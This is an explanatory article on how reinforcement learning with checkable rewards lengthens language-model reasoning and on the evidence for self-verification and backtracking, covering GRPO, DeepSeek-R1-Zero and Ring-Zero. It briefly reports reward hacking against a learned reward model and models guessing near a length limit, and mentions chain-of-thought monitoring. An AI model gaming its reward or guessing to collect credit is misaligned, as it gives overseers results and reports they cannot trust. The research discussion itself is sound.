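# Longer reasoning, self-checking and backtracking in language models trained by reinforcement learning

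## How rewarding correct answers trains a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Since about 2024, developers have widely used an additional kind of training in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. This training makes the kinds of output that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way often write much longer solutions than before. In the text, they check their own steps and drop approaches that aren't working, although they aren't directly rewarded for either. Researchers disagree about how much the training creates this behavior and how much it amplifies what the model already did, whether the checking improves the answers, and whether the text is a usable record of how the network reached them.

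### Why writing more gives the network more to work with

Developers first train the network on a very large body of text. They adjust its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another, so that it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. The result is called a base model. Many developers end this phase with mid-training, which uses a larger share of mathematics, code and often worked reasoning, and the network is still called a base model afterward. A base model continues the text it is given, so after a mathematics problem it may write a solution or another problem.

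To produce an answer, software runs the network on the problem, draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the usual formal version, in which each token is an action and the next situation is the old text plus that token. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same model given the same problem twenty times will write twenty somewhat different answers, some of which may be right.

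The text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought, and a single instance of that text is called a trace. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes the process as generating intermediate tokens and conditioning on them before answering. This helps because a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has a fixed number of layers, and information passes up through them only once per run. A longer problem adds more computation in parallel, but no more steps in sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of sequential steps grows only when the model writes a token and takes it back in as input. A trace of a thousand tokens therefore gives a thousand runs in sequence, each able to build on the ones before. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*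 (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the trace a working memory, since it is the only route by which a result from a late layer can get back to an early one.

For example, He and colleagues used a task that amounts to following a long series of shuffles of a few cards and naming the final order. A model that writes down the current order after every shuffle has one easy step to do per token, while a model that answers at once has to fit the whole series into its fixed stack of layers. The researchers trained small transformers to write the running result. These solved every length tested, from 8 to 128 items, but could only guess when the researchers erased the text. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, erasing the traces of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (weights) lowered their accuracy by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. This second result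 is harder to interpret because nobody knows the best score that a transformer could reach on those problems without a trace. The drop therefore doesn't separate what a single run cannot do from what these particular models never learned to do. It also doesn't show whether the trace accurately describes the computation, since the argument from depth applies equally to text that no human could follow.

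### One step of training

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on methods for training language models after pretraining. Until then, reinforcement learning of language models had mostly relied on a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to score answers. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a program that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with a reference answer; for code, it runs a set of tests. This method only works for problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, for example, left mathematical proofs out of the training problems for the reasoning models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) because the correctness of a proof is hard to determine.

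In a single step of DeepSeek-AI's training, the current model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers in total. The length limit for each answer is 32,768 tokens at the start of the run. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then turns these rewards into advantages, numbers that measure how much better or worse an answer did than the others, and uses the advantages to change the model's weights. The changed model writes the answers for the next step.

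The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Take four answers of which one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Software that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by G − 1, gets +1.5 and −0.5 instead; Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, note that the convention affects the estimate. It does not affect which answers gain.

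With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula simplifies. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). A correct answer therefore influences the update more when correct answers are rarer. Its advantage is about 3.87 if it is the only correct answer among sixteen, but about 0.26 if fifteen of the sixteen are correct. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero (implementations need a guard against dividing by zero here) and the question adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

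In the update, every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more probable in its context, and a negative one makes it less probable. DeepSeek-AI drew 8,192 answers at a time and split them into sixteen batches, so the later batches came from a slightly outdated model. GRPO therefore calculates the ratio ρ of a token's new probability to its probability when sampled, and maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where clip holds ρ between the two bounds. Once ρ passes the bound in the favoured direction, that term no longer contributes to the update. A separate penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model, but DeepSeek-AI replaced the copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so drift can still accumulate over a long run. The way the loss averages over tokens can itself affect the length of answers.

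Every token in an answer receives the same credit, whether or not it helped. If the one correct answer spent its first half on a dead end, the tokens of the dead end receive +1.73, as do those of the sentence that abandons it and the calculation that succeeds. The algorithm therefore cannot distinguish a useful check from a useless one within a single answer. It can do so only across many answers, because steps that appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones to the same question gain credit on balance, while the credit for the rest should roughly cancel out.

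Not all experiments in this field use GRPO. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO descends. PPO trains an additional network to predict the reward. They found it more stable than GRPO and report that performance was "anecdotally similar across algorithms". This evidence is weak, but it gives no reason to think that experiments with the two algorithms study different phenomena.

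### What the training leaves alone

When researchers write that these behaviours appear "without architecture changes", they mean that training changes the values of the weights but not the layers or the connections between them. DeepSeek-AI lists its reasoning model and the earlier, conventionally trained DeepSeek-V3 with the same design and the same size, 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Training adds no memory, search procedure or unit for checking. The length of a trace also depends on the model's next-token probabilities. The model stops when it draws the token that ends its output, so a model that reasons for longer gives this token a lower probability at the points where it used to stop.

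The reward is just as simple and depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on the length of the reasoning or any checking or backtracking in it. Korbak and colleagues compare the reasoning trace in this respect to the network's internal activity, which training also shapes only through its contribution to the result. So the reward can encourage checking only through the correct answers that checking helps produce.

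DeepSeek-AI did give the model some guidance in the zero-RL run. The prompt told it to reason first and answer afterwards, and a small set of rules gave extra reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the proper tags. The developers left the content of the reasoning open, but they also set a limit on its length. *DeepSeekMath* had capped answers at 1,024 tokens, a thirty-second of the later limit, and a model under such a cap can hardly try one approach at length, drop it and carry out another.

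The model's training before reinforcement learning matters more. Usually, supervised fine-tuning comes first and teaches the model to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning follows. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes training with verifiable rewards as this two-stage pipeline, and *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) still calls a fine-tuned model the typical starting point. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, started from a fine-tuned model and scored answers with a learned reward model, which is not the setting GRPO became known for. Zero-RL skips the examples and starts from the base model, as DeepSeek-AI did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its stated reason was that human-written answers often omit explicit reflection and verification, so imitating them might limit the model.

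By contrast, the company began training its released model, DeepSeek-R1, with a "cold start" on thousands of example traces. It took correct traces from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and had people and another model rewrite them, favouring reasoning that included reflection and verification in the first person. The paper warns that the vivid style of the result reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". Self-doubt in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning produces unaided, because the examples already contained such passages. Zero-RL rules out that explanation, but the base model could still have picked up the same behaviour from its pretraining text.

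### Verification, backtracking and ways of counting them

Reflection is the umbrella term for passages in which a model re-examines what it has written, whether or not anything changes as a result. Verification means checking a step or an answer, for instance by substituting it back into the problem. Backtracking means abandoning the current approach and returning to an earlier point to try another. Here is an invented trace for the problem of finding two whole numbers that add up to 20 and multiply to 91:

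> Try 9 and 11: the product is 99. Wait, is 9 × 11 really 99? Yes, and 99 is too large. Guessing pairs could take a while. Go back and call the numbers 10 − d and 10 + d. Their product is 100 − d², so d² = 9 and d = 3. That gives 7 and 13. Check: 7 + 13 = 20 and 7 × 13 = 91.

The question about 9 × 11 is a verification that changes nothing. Comparing 99 with the target is also a verification, and it reveals a failure. The model starts backtracking at "Go back" and verifies the answer by substitution in the last sentence. "Wait" is a revision marker, a word that often opens a reflection, but in this trace it appears in the least useful of these passages.

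The simplest way to count such behaviour is with a word list. DeepSeek-AI asked three experts to suggest reflective words and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". In the trace above, this list finds two matches, "wait" and "check", but misses the backtracking. It would also count every ordinary "but". A raw count also tends to rise as answers get longer, even if the density of reflection stays the same.

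A second language model, used as a judge, can identify behaviours by their meaning. Gandhi and colleagues gave each trace to GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, and asked it to count distinct occurrences of four behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (splitting a problem into intermediate steps) and backward chaining (working back from the goal). The prompt included examples of each. These counts depend on the judge and the examples, and they cover only what is written in the trace. Early in training, one model in the study wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried combinations without comment until one worked, so a count of written checks would fall even though the model was still searching.

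The remaining method is to have people read traces and label the passages. Unlike a word list, people can judge whether a check affected what follows, but having them read thousands of long traces is expensive. Human labels are therefore most practical for small samples or for testing the accuracy of an automatic judge.

### Three senses of "emergent"

DeepSeek-AI describes the "emergent development" of self-reflection and verification, and concludes in the same paper that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential" for complex reasoning. These statements are compatible only because "emergent" can mean several things.

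It can mean that the behaviour is not directly rewarded, which can be checked by reading the reward function and the prompt. This is true of verification and backtracking when the reward depends only on correctness, but it does not establish where those behaviours came from.

It can also mean that the base model lacked the behaviour. This is the strongest claim, and there is some reason to doubt it, because an advantage acts directly only on tokens that the model has written. Gandhi and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful answers. This is a little too strict, since all text runs through the same weights and an update on one passage also changes the probability of passages that nobody sampled. Still, the burden of proof falls on those who claim the behaviour was absent, and absence is hard to establish by sampling. If a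 base model backtracks in one answer out of a thousand, a researcher who reads fifty answers has about a 5% chance of seeing it, while a training round of 8,192 answers would contain about eight cases to learn from.

It can also mean that the behaviour appears suddenly. The evidence for this is a curve over training steps, which needs careful interpretation because a jump may come from a change of settings mid-run, such as DeepSeek-AI's doubling of the length limit at step 8,200. A sudden rise also does not imply that the base model lacked the behaviour. When the behaviour helps, training makes it more frequent, so the next round of answers contains more instances of it, and growth from a low level can look abrupt. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, Qwen-2.5-3B's answers became more accurate and much longer around step 30, but the model had already been verifying and backtracking before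 reinforcement learning began.

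## What developers reported from their training runs

The claim that reinforcement learning teaches language models to correct themselves reached a wide audience when OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through reinforcement learning to recognise and correct its mistakes, to break difficult steps into simpler ones, and "to try a different approach when the current one isn't working".

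The announcement has good evidence that accuracy improved. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74.4% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's conventional model at the time. Two charts show that o1's accuracy rose with the computation used for reinforcement learning and for reasoning before each answer. OpenAI illustrated the behaviours themselves with a few sample traces from o1-preview, an early version, but did not report how often the model corrected itself before or after the training.

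OpenAI disclosed very little about that training. It did not identify the base model, the reward or the problems, or say whether the model had first learned from example traces. It also showed users a summary written by the model instead of the raw traces, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. Outsiders could therefore examine only the published samples, which were too few for a meaningful count. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepted OpenAI's statements about error correction and backtracking and required any guess about the training to be compatible with them. This was reasonable given how little information was available, but the statements themselves needed testing.

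### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek-AI published much more information about how it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, especially in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which also appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The run started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The prompt contained no instruction to reflect or to follow a particular strategy, because DeepSeek-AI wanted to observe how the model developed without one.

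DeepSeek also used only rule-based rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because a language model under long training tends to learn to produce outputs that a learned reward model scores too highly. The company saw this happen with a learned reward for helpfulness, which kept rising while the model's results on programming contests got worse.

The run lasted 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The run took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. DeepSeek-AI puts the cost at $202,000, assuming each processor rents for $2 an hour.

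DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run (the final figure was 71.0% in the paper's first version). The test has only 30 problems, and it took place before July 2024, when the base model's pretraining data ends, so the model may have seen some of the solutions. DeepSeek-AI removed pretraining text that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test problem, but it concedes that this filter misses paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also solved 88.1% of the problems in a Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff, compared with 43.2% for the conventionally trained DeepSeek-V3, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

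The gains were largest on hard problems. DeepSeek-AI tracked the model's accuracy on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty. On levels 1 to 3, the model soon reached 90–95% and stayed there. On level 5, it rose from about 55% to about 90% over the run.

Meanwhile the average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. In the first version of the paper, DeepSeek-AI called this growth "not the result of external adjustments" and described it as a development within the model. The revised version, however, reports that the developers doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and it attributes the jump in both length and accuracy at that point to the change. An answer that hits the limit never reaches its final line and so cannot receive the reward for correctness, which presumably discourages long attempts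 at the hardest problems. Doubling the limit lets more of those attempts finish and be rewarded, though it does not reward length directly. It cannot explain the growth before step 8,200.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek-AI's showpiece is a single trace from an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find, for a > 1, the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x

The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. After some lines that the paper omits, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," followed by a proposal to go through the solution again step by step. DeepSeek-AI presents this as the model learning to spend more time on a problem by re-evaluating its first approach, and calls it an aha moment for the researchers too.

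The passage is certainly a reflection, but as printed it does little for the solution. The equation that the model had reached is correct. It factors into

(x² − x − a)(x² + x + 1 − a) = 0

and from there the answer is a few lines away. After the remark, the model squares both sides of the original equation and isolates the inner root, just as it did the first time. The excerpt ends there, before any correction, new approach or final answer. There may be an error in the omitted lines, and the restart may have led somewhere useful. What the printed text shows, though, is a change of tone followed by a repetition of the same algebra.

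The tone may not be typical either. DeepSeek-AI notes elsewhere in the paper that DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, and that "I" is more common in DeepSeek-R1, which learned from rewritten examples. The developers picked this trace from a run of millions of answers, so it shows that such passages occurred, but finding out how common they were would require counting them.

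### Counting reflective words

DeepSeek-AI counted how often the model used the ten reflective words on its experts' list. The total rose gradually over the run, to between five and seven times its initial level. The word "wait", however, was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI concludes that the model learned different forms of reflection at specific stages of training.

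These are counts of words, and DeepSeek-AI mentions no correction for answer length, which matters a great deal when answers grow from hundreds of tokens to thousands. In an invented example, an early answer has 500 tokens and five of the listed words, and a late answer has 5,000 tokens and thirty of them. The total has risen sixfold, but the rate has fallen from ten per thousand tokens to six. The reported rise is therefore compatible with a model that reflects more often, equally often or less often per page of reasoning. A typical answer did contain more of these words, and a reader who cares how many checks an answer gets may prefer the total, although it also includes every ordinary use of "but".

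Length is a less convincing explanation for "wait". If the word's density had stayed constant, doubling the average length would only have doubled its count, which would hardly turn a rare word into a series of spikes. The timing complicates this, however, because the spikes appear to begin after step 8,000 and the developers doubled the length limit at step 8,200. The old limit cut off the longest traces, on the hardest problems, where one would expect most of the restarts.

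The model may also have begun to open its reflections with "wait" instead of another word, such as "however", which would produce the same curve for "wait" even if the model checked its work no more often. Counts per thousand tokens around step 8,200, or a second run with an unchanged limit, would help to separate these explanations. The only evidence for a sudden onset is the count of one word in one run, at a point where the settings changed. The total for all ten words, a broader measure, rose gradually.

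### Reproductions on smaller models

Other groups soon tried to repeat the result with open base models. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, both from 2025, are detailed public accounts of such runs on mathematics. Zhang, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Kuaishou added programming problems in *SRPO* (2025). They complained that the leading developers, including DeepSeek-AI, had disclosed little about their core training methods.

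They started with Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters on which DeepSeek-AI had also tried zero-RL. They copied the DeepSeek-R1-Zero template and rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus for the right format and a small deduction for mixing languages. The model trained on mathematics for 840 steps and then on programming as well. After a little over 1,000 steps in total, it solved 50.0% of AIME 2024, level with DAPO. DeepSeek-AI had reached 47.0% from the same base model in about ten times as many steps.

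The team measured reflection by looking for three groups of phrases, which signal rechecking ("recheck", "double check"), hesitation ("wait", "but", "maybe", "aha") and exploration ("another approach", "hold on"). An answer with at least one of these phrases counts as an "aha response". The team reports little checking early in the run and a gradual increase afterwards.

This measure is even more sensitive to length than DeepSeek-AI's. Since "but" is on the list, almost any long piece of English prose will contain a match, and an answer with one match counts the same as an answer with fifty. The share of answers with a match would probably have risen even if the model had only become wordier. It is still of some interest that the team describes the increase as gradual, because this run had a length limit of 10,000 tokens and the team doesn't report raising it mid-run, as DeepSeek-AI did.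 But the two teams counted different things on models of very different size, so I would not put much weight on the comparison.

*SRPO* also makes a more informative comparison between training runs on different kinds of problems. When the model trained only on mathematics, its answers kept getting longer, and it wrote out careful steps and re-examined them, even on programming tasks. When it trained only on programming, its answers stayed short and often went straight to the code. When it trained on a mixture of the two from the start, its answers showed limited growth in length. The evidence is limited to length curves and selected examples, but it suggests that rewarding correct answers does not produce long, self-checking text on every kind of problem.

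### Ring-Zero and its trillion-parameter model

In July 2026, Tang, Cao and colleagues at Ant Group and several Chinese universities reported zero-RL on a much larger scale in *Ring-Zero*. They started from the base model Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which has a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for any one token. They also trained a smaller model from the same family, with 104 billion parameters.

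Base models tend to write short answers, so the team set up the first stage to produce long ones. They summed the loss over all the tokens of an answer instead of averaging it, so a correct answer of 2,000 tokens contributes twice as many terms to the update as a correct answer of 1,000. In separate runs on the smaller model, answers grew longer with summing, but their length stayed flat with averaging. The length limit started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps, which brings it to 64,000 at step 3,200. The team also switched to harder problems after 2,800 steps. Because of these choices, the growth in length is poor evidence of what a reward for correctness does on its own.

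After the first of four phases, the model solved 84.2% of the problems on AIME 2026 and 89.1% of those on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had solved 77.9% on the 2024 test.

| Phase | What the team did | Accuracy on AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First reinforcement learning stage | Summed the loss over tokens and raised the length limit in steps | 84.2% |
| Self-distillation | Fine-tuned the base model on shortened correct traces | 88.1% |
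| Second reinforcement learning stage | Averaged the loss within each answer | 92.5% |
| Third reinforcement learning stage | Trained three response modes with different length limits | 68.8%, 90.8% and 91.4% |

Self-distillation matters most for the question of where the behaviours come from. For each problem, the developers took the first-stage model's shortest correct trace and had the model delete whatever it judged redundant. They say this removed repetitive verification steps. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the edited traces. After that, the amount of checking in the model's text depends partly on what the editing kept. The later stages also fall outside zero-RL as defined here because they start from a fine-tuned model, although the fine-tuning examples came from the model's own earlier training.

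The editing seems to have worked. Tang and colleagues report that their model used an average of 6,368 tokens on AIME problems that it and four competitors all solved, less than half of what the others used. This kind of training therefore doesn't have to produce very long traces.

The reward also changed during training. At first, a rule compared each answer with the reference answer. As the problems became harder and their answers took more varied forms, the developers switched to using another language model to judge whether answers were correct.

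### Five behaviours and the evidence for them

The developers say that five behaviours appeared spontaneously in the trillion-parameter model: self-verification, parallel reasoning, structured formatting, an anthropomorphic tone and what they call "context anxiety". They give one to three sample traces of each behaviour but no frequencies, and they don't state which training step each trace came from, so a reader cannot tell when a behaviour appeared or whether it became more common.

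The sample for self-verification is a routine geometry problem about the volume of liquid in a cylindrical tank lying on its side. The model obtains a result, compares it with a formula it recalls, and rechecks an integral. Everything agrees, so the model keeps its original answer, 320π/3 − 80√3 cubic feet, which is correct.

Parallel reasoning means trying several approaches within one trace. In the sample problem, a bride at a church door receives ten red and ten white roses in random order. She steps forward for each red rose and back for each white one, and the model must find the probability that she enters the church. Under the heading "Alternative Approach", it recalls a general formula and settles on 10/11. The team says the model commits to an answer only when independent lines of evidence converge, but the printed excerpt doesn't support this. The model begins by assuming that the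 bride must get ten steps ahead, which requires the first ten roses all to be red and has a probability of 1 in 184,756. 10/11 is the probability that she ever gets one step past the door. That is the sensible reading of the problem, but it contradicts the model's starting assumption, and the model doesn't resolve the conflict in the excerpt.

The team uses "context anxiety" to describe a model breaking off a derivation and guessing as it nears the length limit. Training could plausibly encourage this, because an unfinished answer gets no reward and a guess is sometimes right. In the sample, the model has to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal. It mentions the time it has spent and the ambiguity of the problem, then guesses 20, which is the number of smallest triangles. The full count is 110. The model is clearly guessing, but it does not mention a token limit. To support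 their interpretation, the developers would need to show that such guesses cluster near the limit and shift when the limit changes.

The other two behaviours have likely sources outside the reward. The model divides its solutions under headings such as "Step 1", probably because the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Its anthropomorphic tone includes phrases like "brain fart" and "wing it", which the developers suspect come from internet forums in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning may have made these phrases more frequent, but it probably didn't introduce them.

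The developers found that their 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to bring out structured formatting and self-verification, while their trillion-parameter model did not. They take this as support for the "bitter lesson", the view that general methods with more computation eventually beat human-designed ones. The result also suggests that the same kind of training produces different behaviour from different base models. The size of the difference is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how often either model verified its work.

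### The missing comparison

DeepSeek-AI and the Kuaishou team both found that some written signs of reflection became more common during training, using different word lists and base models that differ about twentyfold in size. Neither count shows how much of the increase was useful checking, but it would be surprising if both increases were due entirely to longer text.

The cause is harder to identify, because the developers were trying to build strong models and changed whatever seemed likely to help. DeepSeek-AI raised the length limit, and Tang and colleagues changed the limit, the problems and the loss. Isolating the cause would require two runs that differ in only one setting, and main training runs at this scale have no such comparison run.

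A training curve is also poor evidence of whether the behaviour was absent beforehand. DeepSeek-AI's figures show that the model already used some of the reflective words before reinforcement learning, since their total could rise to five or seven times its initial level only if that level was above zero. Some of those early matches were presumably an ordinary "but", so this does not prove that the base model checked its work.

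DeepSeek-AI also acknowledges that the base model could have learned such passages from its pretraining data. It did not deliberately add synthetic text, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also says that the mathematical and programming content exposed the base model to a significant volume of reasoning traces, so the model could generate plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to select and improve. Tang and colleagues likewise write that reinforcement learning cannot supply mathematical concepts that are missing from pretraining. Both teams describe the behavior as spontaneous discovery, yet they attribute much of the training's success to the base model. To measure the base model's contribution, researchers have to sample it directly and score its answers in the same way as the trained model's.

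## Why a reward for correct answers can lengthen reasoning

Developers report that answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, but they don't isolate the cause. Longer answers may be correct more often, in which case a reward for correctness makes them more frequent. The formula that turns rewards into weight changes may also treat long and short answers differently, so that answers lengthen even when the extra length doesn't improve accuracy. The developers' settings, especially the length limit, may also allow or encourage longer answers. These causes can all operate in the same training run, and they look alike on a plot of average length.

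### What extra tokens allow a transformer to compute

Merrill and Sabharwal proved how the set of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. They assume a fixed number of layers, ideal weights, and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The number of intermediate tokens depends on the length n of the input:

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
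|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve |
| About log n | At most the problems in L, which a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

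A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and updates its state after each symbol it reads. The card-shuffling task described earlier works this way, with the current order of the cards as the state. A transformer that answers immediately cannot simulate every such machine on inputs of every length, unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are equal. It can if it writes one token per input symbol, because each token can record the current state for the transformer to read back.

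The general proof builds a transformer that carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for each token it writes. So t tokens are enough for any computation of t steps. For example, a transformer can decide whether one point in a directed network can be reached from another using a number of tokens proportional to n². Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a transformer with t tokens cannot solve problems that need much more than t + log n units of memory. They found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens helps, so a few extra words may add little.

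Li, Liu and colleagues proved a related result in 2024. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises it as showing that a chain of thought lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers and finite precision solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

These theorems give a reason why longer answers could be better. Their main limitation is that the positive results by Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable weights exist but don't show that training will find them. Those results also assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified way of normalising each layer's input. They describe what happens as inputs grow, so they don't give the number of tokens that a particular competition problem requires.

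### How a rare kind of answer can take over

An invented example shows how a reward for correctness can increase length without rewarding it. Suppose a model writes long traces 10% of the time and short ones 90% of the time. The long traces succeed 60% of the time and the short ones 20%. Each update multiplies a style's share by exp(success rate) and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. The ratio of long to short traces therefore grows by a factor of exp(0.6 − 0.2) ≈ 1.49 per update. If short traces have 200 tokens and long ones 2,000, the results are:

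| Updates | Share of long traces | Overall success rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 24% | 380 tokens |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | about 1,010 tokens |
| 10 | 86% | 54% | about 1,750 tokens |

Average length rose more than fourfold and accuracy more than doubled because the model used the long style more often, although neither style itself became longer or more accurate. How fast this happens depends on the size of the update, which I chose for convenience. The success rates determine which style becomes more common, so if the long traces had succeeded only 10% of the time, the same rule would have made them rarer.

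A style with a share of zero never grows under this rule, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. In a real network, updates can also affect text that wasn't sampled, but a style too rare to appear among the sampled answers receives no direct reinforcement.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied this mechanism in a task simple enough for proofs. The input is a row of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product, called the parity. For the input +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the answer is −1. A short demonstration gives only this answer, while a long one gives the running product after each number: +1, −1, +1, +1, −1. The researchers pretrained small transformers on a mixture of the two, with a fraction p of the demonstrations being long.

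The long demonstrations are easy to learn from because each step multiplies only two numbers. The short ones are very hard to learn from because the product can't be predicted better than chance even from all but one of the numbers. After pretraining, the model therefore writes a long, correct answer with probability p and a short guess otherwise. Half the guesses are right, so its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2, or 62.5% when p = 0.25.

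The researchers also tested the model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The result depends on whether p is above one third. All long answers begin with the first input number, and so do half of the short ones, by chance. After the model writes that number, continuing has weight p and stopping has weight (1 − p)/2. If p is below one third, stopping is more probable, so the model always gives a one-number answer and is right only half the time.

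Reinforcement learning changes the mixture. In its simplest version, called STaR, the model writes answers, the developers discard the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. All the long answers survive but only half of the short ones, so the new fraction is

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

and the ratio of long to short answers doubles with each round. Starting from 10%, the share of long answers rises to 18%, 31% and 47%. In the third round it passes one third, and accuracy under greedy decoding jumps from 50% to 100%. A steady shift in the mixture can therefore produce a sudden jump on a test, although the model could already write the long answers before the reinforcement learning began.

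Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified model made of linear predictors, with a reward that checks every step of the trace. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, so long demonstrations can be quite rare, as long as they don't become exponentially rarer as d grows. Transformers behaved the same way in experiments that used GRPO and rewarded only the final answer. With 50 input numbers and p = 0.25, greedy accuracy was still at chance after about ten million pretraining sequences. GRPO then raised it to 100% after comparatively few samples, while the greedy answer grew from 1 number to 50.

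The long answers helped because the model could learn them from a reasonable amount of data. The theorems about depth don't explain this gain, since even a shallow transformer can compute parity in one run, given the right weights. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore describe the growth in length as a learning phenomenon, and they point out that theorems about capacity don't explain why training would lengthen answers.

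When the team began reinforcement learning too early in pretraining, the model's answers sometimes grew longer, but it still failed to solve new examples. On a harder task, multiplying two seven-digit numbers, only 10% of the demonstrations were long. The model did not learn to use the long form during pretraining in any of three runs, and reinforcement learning could not make up for this.

In a less artificial test, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, an open base model from Meta, on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with a worked solution. GRPO quickly raised the model's accuracy to the level it reached when every example included a worked solution, and its answers grew longer. With more training, accuracy and length kept rising, and the answers eventually stopped resembling the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suggest that the model was by then drawing on its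 pretraining, which is plausible, but they did not trace those answers to particular pretraining text.

This explanation assumes, as the researchers openly state, that the training text already contains correct, detailed demonstrations, though they may be rare. The parity traces also contain no verification or backtracking. They show why a longer style spreads if it succeeds more often, but whether self-checking is such a style has to be tested separately.

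### The length bias in GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found a different cause of growth in the algorithm itself. In its original form, GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the answer. Leaving out the clipping, a token in answer i receives a credit of

A_i / |o_i|

where A_i is the answer's advantage and |o_i| is its length. In the earlier example with one correct answer out of four, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. If a wrong answer has 100 tokens, each token gets −0.0058. If it has 1,000 tokens, each gets −0.00058, a tenth of the penalty. Correct answers show the opposite pattern, since each token of a short one gets more credit than each token of a long one.

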